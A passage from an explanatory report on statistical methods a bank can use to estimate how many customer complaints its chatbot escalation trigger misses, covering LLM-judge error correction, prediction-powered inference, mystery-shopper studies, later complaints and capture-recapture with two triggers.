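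Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide confidence intervals for the corrected figure and show when the correction is worthwhile. The bank can use a fixed number of human labels either to calibrate the LLM or to estimate the rate directly without it. By their formula, if the true rate is 0.4% and the LLM's sensitivity is 90%, calibrating it is better only when its specificity is above about 99.7%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two AI replies, was accurate enough for calibration to beat using human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set of comparisons.

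Dobi and colleagues write their prompts to keep false alarms as low as possible without losing too much recall, and they apply the correction only when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the bank's example, at a specificity of 99%, false alarms make up two thirds of the measured rate.

The correction also fails if the labeller misses nearly all real cases. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic quality check on a food-ordering assistant that passed all 100 conversations in a test batch in which people confirmed 23 defects. With a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, the formula becomes 0/0. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge behind the check noted suspected bugs in 125, but the check responded only to crashes and fixed rules, so the notes had no effect. Before trusting a low flag rate, the bank should run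 some known complaints through the whole system and see whether it flags them.

### Combining human and LLM labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. People and the LLM both label a random sample, and the LLM also labels everything else. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + *λ* × (LLM rate overall − LLM rate in the sample)

Suppose reviewers find complaints in 0.5% of the sample, while the LLM flags 1.2% of the sample and 1.5% of all silent conversations. The sample seems to contain slightly fewer suspicious conversations than average, so the estimate should rise by *λ* times the 0.3-point difference. The basic method sets *λ* to 1, which gives 0.8%. A tuned version, PPI++, chooses the *λ* that minimises the variance of the estimate. For an LLM with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, that *λ* is about 0.31, which gives 0.59%.

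*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, the basic method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction and no standard method beats the tuned version. On Chatbot Arena data, with people labelling a tenth of the comparisons, the tuned version's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost useless, at 76 to 96 points wide.

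Those comparisons were close to evenly split, and even the paper's simulations went no lower than a true rate of 10%. For a complaint rate of 0.5% and an LLM with 99% specificity, Chen and colleagues' formulas give the basic method about twice the variance of ignoring the LLM altogether. With the tuned version, 1,000 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,400 would without the LLM, or about 3,800 if specificity were 99.9%. An LLM labeller that rarely raises a false alarm is therefore much more useful to the bank than one that catches a few more complaints.

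Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference assumes the human-labelled sample has the same complaint rate as the conversations under study, so labels from March can bias an estimate for June. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the rate changes, as long as the LLM's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A bank that labels a fresh random sample each month largely avoids this problem, and the tuned method is the better choice for it.

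A judge's sensitivity and specificity may change with the model being judged. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had an LLM judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's Youden's index, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Fiedler shows that using one model's calibration for both can make the worse model look better, with an interval that excludes the true value.

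The bank would make a similar mistake if it measured the LLM's sensitivity on complaints in general. The trigger has already caught many of the easy ones, so those left in the silent conversations are harder to detect. If the LLM catches 90% of all complaints but only 50% of these, the flag rate of 1.5% implies about 1,008 misses and a recall of 47%, whereas using the 90% figure would give 62%. The bank should calibrate the labeller on silent conversations and repeat this whenever it changes the trigger.

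A simpler way to use the LLM is to have people read all 1,482 conversations it flags, which takes about 124 hours. If the LLM has 90% sensitivity and the true rate is 0.56%, those conversations contain about 500 complaints, and the bank can help those customers as well as count them. The bank would still need a random sample from the 97,318 conversations that neither the trigger nor the LLM flagged. If a sample of 500 contained no complaints, the whole group could still contain up to 584.

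### Keeping the estimate up to date

Recall can change even if nobody edits the trigger. The bank may introduce a new fee, customers may start using AI to write their messages, or a supplier may update the model behind an LLM judge. An estimate made before such a change doesn't account for it.

Small monthly samples are slow to show a change. Suppose the bank reads 1,000 silent conversations a month and usually finds about four complaints. If it investigates whenever it finds nine or more, it will get a false alarm in about one month in 50, but it will notice a doubling of misses in only 41% of months. With 5,000 conversations a month and a threshold of 30 complaints, it would notice the doubling in about 95% of months.

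Signals that take less work to collect can prompt a closer look. The bank can track how often the trigger fires, how the second score is distributed, and how many conversations that did not trigger are flagged by the LLM. These signals don't measure recall. If firings drop from 1,200 to 1,000, customers may be complaining less, or the trigger may be missing more complaints. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro likewise note that methods without labels can reveal a shift in the data but don't directly estimate the error rate.

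Pinterest's system alerts a member of staff when the weekly figure moves by more than a set amount. False alarms from the LLM tend to raise the measured rate of rare violations, so Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect. They rerun the labeller on the same posts and send experts the ones that most influence the estimate. If the labeller is at fault, they remeasure its error rates and correct the figures for the affected days.

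The scores that Pinterest uses to choose posts can also drift. As with stratified sampling, worse scores mainly widen the interval, because each post is still weighted according to its known chance of selection. The formula for that chance includes a small constant so that even a post with a very low score can be selected.

To tell whether the labeller or the conversations have changed, the bank can keep a few hundred past conversations with agreed human labels and run the LLM on them every month. If the LLM's labels for this fixed set change, the labeller has changed. If they stay the same but the LLM flags a larger share of new conversations, the conversations have probably changed. The fixed set doesn't measure how well the LLM handles new kinds of complaint, so people still have to label some recent conversations.

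### Reading customers' conversations

Every method here requires people to read chats in which customers may have mentioned debts, illness or a divorce. This counts as processing personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, so the bank needs a legal basis and should use no more data than the purpose requires. Wei and colleagues thought they needed a justification even for using public posts, and relied partly on the GDPR's provisions for scientific research. A bank checking its own trigger can't assume those provisions apply.

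A sampling method that needs half as many labels exposes half as many customers' conversations to a human reader. An LLM labeller reduces human reading but processes every conversation, possibly on another company's computers. The bank could limit this exposure by running the LLM on its own computers or only on a random sample.

Some privacy measures can bias the recall estimate. Suppose the bank excludes from review the 10% of non-triggering conversations that mention health or serious financial trouble. If the complaint rate is 0.4% in the remaining conversations but 2% in the excluded ones, the trigger missed about 554 complaints and its recall is 62%. If the bank assumed the two groups had the same complaint rate, it would report 70%. Instead of excluding all the sensitive conversations, the bank could let a few specially trained staff read a sample of them.

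Removing personal details can also remove evidence that a conversation should have triggered escalation. If software deletes dates and amounts, "You took £12 on the 3rd, and again today" loses most of its meaning. Replacing each date and amount with a consistent substitute protects the customer and keeps the repeated charge visible.

Full anonymisation would prevent the bank from identifying customers whose complaints were missed. Those customers are still waiting for help, and at a British firm the eight-week deadline for a final response is already running. The bank should therefore keep a secure link between each sampled conversation and the customer's account, and draw the sample weekly so that most of the eight weeks remain when a reviewer finds a missed complaint.

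## What can test customers, later complaints and a second trigger reveal?

Random sampling is slow because reviewers spend most of their time on chats that contain no complaint. The bank can save time by reviewing chats that it knows or suspects contain one. It can send in test customers, trace later complaints back to earlier chats, or run a second trigger to find complaints the first one missed.

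### Test customers

A test customer is a person who contacts the bank with a need agreed in advance. The condition is present in every such chat, so recall is the share of these chats in which the trigger fires. This method works however rare the condition is in live traffic. Unlike a regulator's covert testers, test customers work for the bank. They also type as people do, which simulated customers do not.

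The most relevant published test is the Lending Standards Board's *The LSB explores* (2025). The board was an independent body that oversaw standards for British lenders. It had 190 mystery shoppers contact ten banks and lenders by webchat about subjects from account queries to money worries, then score the experience against a fixed matrix.

| What shoppers felt | Live chat with a person | Chatbot |
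|---|---|---|
| The firm picked up signs of financial difficulty | 73% | 57% |
| The firm addressed signs of vulnerability | 50% | 31% |
| Confident about the next steps | 82% | 54% |

The chatbots did worse than human staff on every measure in the table, but half the shoppers who chatted with a person also felt that signs of vulnerability went unaddressed. A bank that wants its trigger to catch 90% of these cases may be setting a much higher standard than its own staff meet.

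In one conversation in the report, a customer writes that a payment is due this month, that they have just been made redundant, and that they might struggle to pay. The chatbot asks for "a few key words". The customer explains again that they have lost their job and will struggle to pay, and the chatbot suggests key words such as "make a payment". It never offers a person, even though the customer had stated the problem outright twice. Another shopper had to rephrase the question or pick from a list eight times before the chatbot offered a live agent. In a case closer to an implied trigger, a third shopper mentioned an operation, and the chatbot did not ask how it might affect them.

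The percentages record what shoppers felt, so they don't measure a trigger's recall. A shopper would probably report that a chatbot had missed the problem if it silently alerted staff, but might credit it with noticing if it sent a sympathetic reply with a link and alerted nobody.

The report doesn't give the size of each group, and only some of the 190 shoppers would have hinted at a vulnerability. If 40 did so in each channel, the 19-point gap would have a margin of error of about 21 points. Customers usually had to go through a chatbot before reaching a person. If the board counted chats that a bot had successfully passed to staff as live chats, the chatbot column leaves out some successful handoffs.

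Many of the bots relied on menus and pre-set statements, and no trigger can detect a hardship that the customer has no way to type. The shoppers were unusually comfortable with technology. Seven in ten rated their confidence at 10 out of 10 and none rated it below 5, so less confident customers may well fare worse. In the report, 65% of chatbot users felt that their circumstances were understood, but Financial Institutions News reported 35%. The two figures add up to 100%, so somebody may have reversed the figure.

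The board will not repeat the study. The Lending Standards Board's *Mind the Gap* (2025), published that October, marked the end of its work.

Two newer tests come from companies that sell related products. Hilfrank (2026), in *Financial services*, describes how Parloa, which makes customer-service AI, had its own AI agents assess 10,000 company websites. When the agents asked financial firms' chatbots for a human, they got one only 10.1% of the time. That rate is very low, since a direct request is the easiest condition for a trigger. But some of the chatbots may have had no staff to transfer to, or may have required users to log in first, and a better trigger would fix neither problem.

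The Canary's *Bank AI chatbots are failing disabled, immigrant and older users* (2026) reports a study by Kindlee, which audits financial chatbots. Kindlee ran 98 scripted conversations at nine institutions and rated 82.7% of interactions with vulnerable users as severe or critical failures. The ranking of firms means little, because Kindlee devised the score itself and used six customer profiles, which leaves fewer than two conversations on average for each profile at each institution. The individual cases are more useful. In one, a chatbot told an elderly customer to log into online banking after the customer had said they had no digital access.

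A bank can avoid most of these weaknesses by running its own test. It can check its records to see whether the trigger fired rather than ask the shopper, and it can give testers a situation instead of a script so that they choose their own words. Testers can also report how well things went after the handoff, which a log of trigger firings would not show. The shopper from Money and Mental Health, whose chatbot brought in staff within a minute, told the adviser they weren't comfortable using the phone. According to Stevens, the adviser then moved the chat straight to the specialist team.

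As with a test suite, the bank still needs real conversations to learn what share of complaints are implied. Few firms seem to even run tests. TechRound reports an industry survey in which only 27% tested their AI with vulnerable-customer scenarios.

### Complaints that arrive later

A customer whose complaint the trigger missed may phone the next day, write a letter, or go to the Ombudsman months later. The bank already logs those contacts, and it can use them to find misses:

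1. Each week, list the new complaints that came in by other channels.
2. Use the account number to find any chat the same customer had about the same subject in the previous few months.
3. Set aside the chats in which the trigger fired.
4. Have reviewers read the rest, mixed with ordinary chats, and decide whether each one already contained a complaint.

Reviewers should read the chats without knowing which customers complained later. Somebody who has just read an angry letter about a £12 fee will read anger into "What's the £12 on the 3rd for?" Some customers who complained later only asked a question in the chat and became unhappy afterwards, so the trigger correctly didn't fire.

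Each confirmed miss contains a real customer's own words, so it is an excellent addition to the test suite. But counting these misses gives only an upper limit on recall. Suppose the trigger caught 900 complaints and missed 395, and 15% of the missed customers came back. The bank would find 59 misses and calculate a recall of 900/959, or 94%, when the true figure is about 70%.

It could correct for this if it knew what share of the customers it missed come back. It can't estimate that share from the customers whose complaints it caught, because most of them got help and had less reason to come back.

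Later complaints don't include customers who gave up, and the bank can't tell those customers from satisfied ones. *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers* (Jones, 2026) reports research by the customer-service company ArvatoConnect in which 26% of financially vulnerable people had abandoned an attempt to get help from a financial provider. In a survey of 2,000 UK adults for The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers*, 17% of vulnerable adults had left a banking or payment task incomplete, compared with 5% of others. Neither survey asked about missed complaints. But if vulnerable customers are also more likely to drop a complaint, later complaints will come disproportionately from confident, persistent people, and the bank will improve its trigger mainly for them. A fall in later complaints could also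 mean that more customers have given up.

Repeat contacts are a quicker signal, because a customer may open a second chat long before writing a letter. The FCA describes a smaller firm that used complaint themes, customer feedback and repeat contacts to discover that routine queries were turning into complaints when nobody was responsible for the case. The firm now checks unresolved queries and repeat contacts every week and assigns each one to a named member of staff. In the same review, the FCA criticises firms that rely on lagging indicators, and the number of complaints to the Ombudsman lags more than most.

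### Estimating the total from two triggers

A bank can try capture-recapture with two triggers. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

Suppose trigger A catches 900 complaints in a month, trigger B catches 700, and 600 of these are the same.

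| | B fires | B silent |
|---|---|---|
| A fires | 600 | 300 |
| A silent | 100 | unknown |

B caught 600 of A's 900 complaints, or two thirds. If B also catches two thirds of all complaints, its 700 imply a total of

900 × 700 / 600 = 1,050

and A's recall is 900/1,050, or 86%. The unknown cell can also be calculated directly. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of how many Belgian cases two reporting systems had both missed, multiplies the two "only one source" counts and divides by the overlap. Here that gives 300 × 100 / 600 = 50.

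The overlap estimate also looks very precise, because the interval formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance* puts the total between 1,032 and 1,068. The random sample of silent conversations gave a higher total of about 1,295, but its interval runs from 1,008 to 1,909, so chance alone could explain the gap. There is also good reason to expect the overlap estimate to be too low.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies a more elaborate version of the method to deaths in Gaza, lists four assumptions behind the simple formula:

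- The population doesn't change between the two catches.
- Every member is equally likely to be caught.
- Being caught once doesn't affect the chance of being caught again.
- Nobody misidentifies a member.

The first assumption holds if both triggers read the same month's chats. The second and third both fail, because implied complaints are hard for either trigger to detect. Suppose there are 1,295 complaints, and 245 are so indirect that neither trigger fires on them. On the other 1,050, the two triggers work independently and produce the counts in the table. The formula then gives 1,050, which is the right total for the complaints the triggers can detect, but leaves out the 245 that the bank most needs to know about.

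If 1,295 is right, B caught two thirds of the complaints that A caught but only 100 of the 395 that A missed. An odds ratio measures this dependence. It is the odds that B catches a complaint A caught, divided by the odds that B catches one A missed. An odds ratio of 1 means the triggers are independent. The estimated number of complaints missed by both is 50 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Total | Recall of A |
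|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,050 | 86% |
| 2 | 100 | 1,100 | 82% |
| 4 | 200 | 1,200 | 75% |
| 5.9 | 295 | 1,295 | about 70% |
| 10 | 500 | 1,500 | 60% |

The counts from two triggers can't show which row is right, so the bank should report several of them.

Dependence can be strong even between different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The nine were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All of them were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of those items may be debatable, as are many implied complaints. Two LLM judges are therefore a poor pair for this estimate.

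Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true total was known. The test replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, with 316 to 353 actions in each run, while two logging systems lost records because the software feeding them went down at the same time. With only those two logs, the 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. Theodoro then added a different kind of record, the state of the system's data after the actions. The interval then contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if another 23 runs with technical faults are all counted as failures. The odds ratio between the logs and this new record was close to 1 in a typical run.

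Bad estimates showed no sign of being wrong. In Theodoro's earlier tests with simulated losses, a modest change in which records went missing cut the interval's success rate from 95% to 19% while barely changing its width. Matching records by description instead of by an exact identifier also lowered the success rate, in one setting from 95% to 40%. A bank could have the same problem if it links complaints to chats by subject and date instead of by account number.

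Later complaints could be paired with A because they are a different kind of record from a text trigger, but A's firing affects who complains again. Suppose 15% of the 395 missed customers complain again, or 59, but only 5% of the 900 whose complaints A caught, or 45, because most of those got help. The later list then has 104 names, including 45 from A's list, and the estimate is 900 × 104 / 45 = 2,080, far above the true 1,295. A bank can avoid this by running a new trigger on chats from before it went live, when its results couldn't have affected anyone. Customers who complain loudly may still be both easier to detect and more likely to write in, which would push the estimate down again.

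*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because testing for dependence between two requires a third. But a third text trigger with the same blind spots would add little. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* describes a lower-bound formula by the statistician Anne Chao as less affected by dependence. The two-source version of this formula gives about 1,067 on the bank's counts, still far below 1,295.

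False alarms cause the opposite error. Suppose A and B each fire 1,200 times in the month and fire together on 700 conversations. These raw counts would give an estimate of 1,200 × 1,200 / 700, or about 2,057 complaints. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to references in a mathematical library, explains that a false match can enlarge one list without enlarging the overlap. People have to read B's firings and remove the false alarms before calculating the estimate.

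The best use of a second trigger may be reading the cases that only it caught. In *What Prediction Markets Can See*, Adegbenro (2026) ran a keyword search on 2,000 betting-market listings and separately classified them by meaning to find those about Africa or Latin America. Both methods found the same 30, the keyword search alone found another 19, and the classification alone found another 26. The overlap formula estimates a total of about 91, but Adegbenro warned that the two methods were correlated and treated the result as a diagnosis. One of the 26 was an example of a fault already under repair, in which an early filter dropped listings that named a country only through its leader, such as Maduro for Venezuela. The bank's 100 complaints that only B caught could reveal a similar fault in A.

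To choose between the rows of the odds-ratio table, the bank can read a random 2,000 of the 98,300 conversations on which neither trigger fired, which takes about 167 hours. The sample will contain about one complaint if there are 50 among the 98,300, and about six if there are 295.

### What two triggers catch together

A bank that already runs a second trigger can also escalate whenever either one fires. The combined recall is

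recall of A + recall of B − share of complaints that both catch

The subtraction avoids double-counting complaints that both triggers caught. If the triggers are independent, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − recall of A) × (1 − recall of B), because the chance that both miss a complaint is then the product of their individual miss rates.

With 1,295 complaints in all, A's recall is 69.5% and B's is 54.1%. If the two triggers were independent, their combined recall would be 86%. Together they catch 1,000 complaints, or 77%, so B adds less than half as much recall as it would under independence.

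B also brings its own false alarms. A has 300, and B's 1,200 firings include 500. If 100 are the same conversations, the choices look like this:

| Rule | Complaints caught | Recall | False alarms | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 900 | 69.5% | 300 | 75% | 100 hours |
| Either fires | 1,000 | 77% | 700 | 59% | 142 hours |
| Both must fire | 600 | 46% | 100 | 86% | 58 hours |

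Adding B catches 100 more complaints but raises 400 more false alarms, or four per extra complaint. That is well worth it for a bank that considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms. Requiring both triggers to fire saves staff time but misses a third of the complaints that A caught on its own.

A crude second trigger can add many false matches. Adegbenro calculated that simply adding broad place names and political terms would have let in false matches with about $479 million of trading volume, including San Jose Sharks games that the search matched to Costa Rica.

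More triggers of the same kind may not close the gap either. *InterA11y* (2026), a study of tools that look for accessibility faults in websites, combined 65 rules from eleven rule-based checkers. The combined set found only 33.5% of the faults, and 30.3% of its reports were wrong. The test deliberately included many unusual cases, and web pages aren't conversations, but a bank that buys a fourth keyword list could easily have the same problem.

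Signals of a different kind look more promising. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a system either decided cases itself or sent them to a person. Combining a language model's judgement with other signals raised the share of would-be errors sent to a person from about 68% to 87%. But the share of cases the system decided alone fell from 51–59% to about 21%, so much of the gain came from sending people far more cases. A bank should compare A and B together with A alone at the same number of escalations, since lowering A's threshold might catch as many of the missing complaints as adding B.
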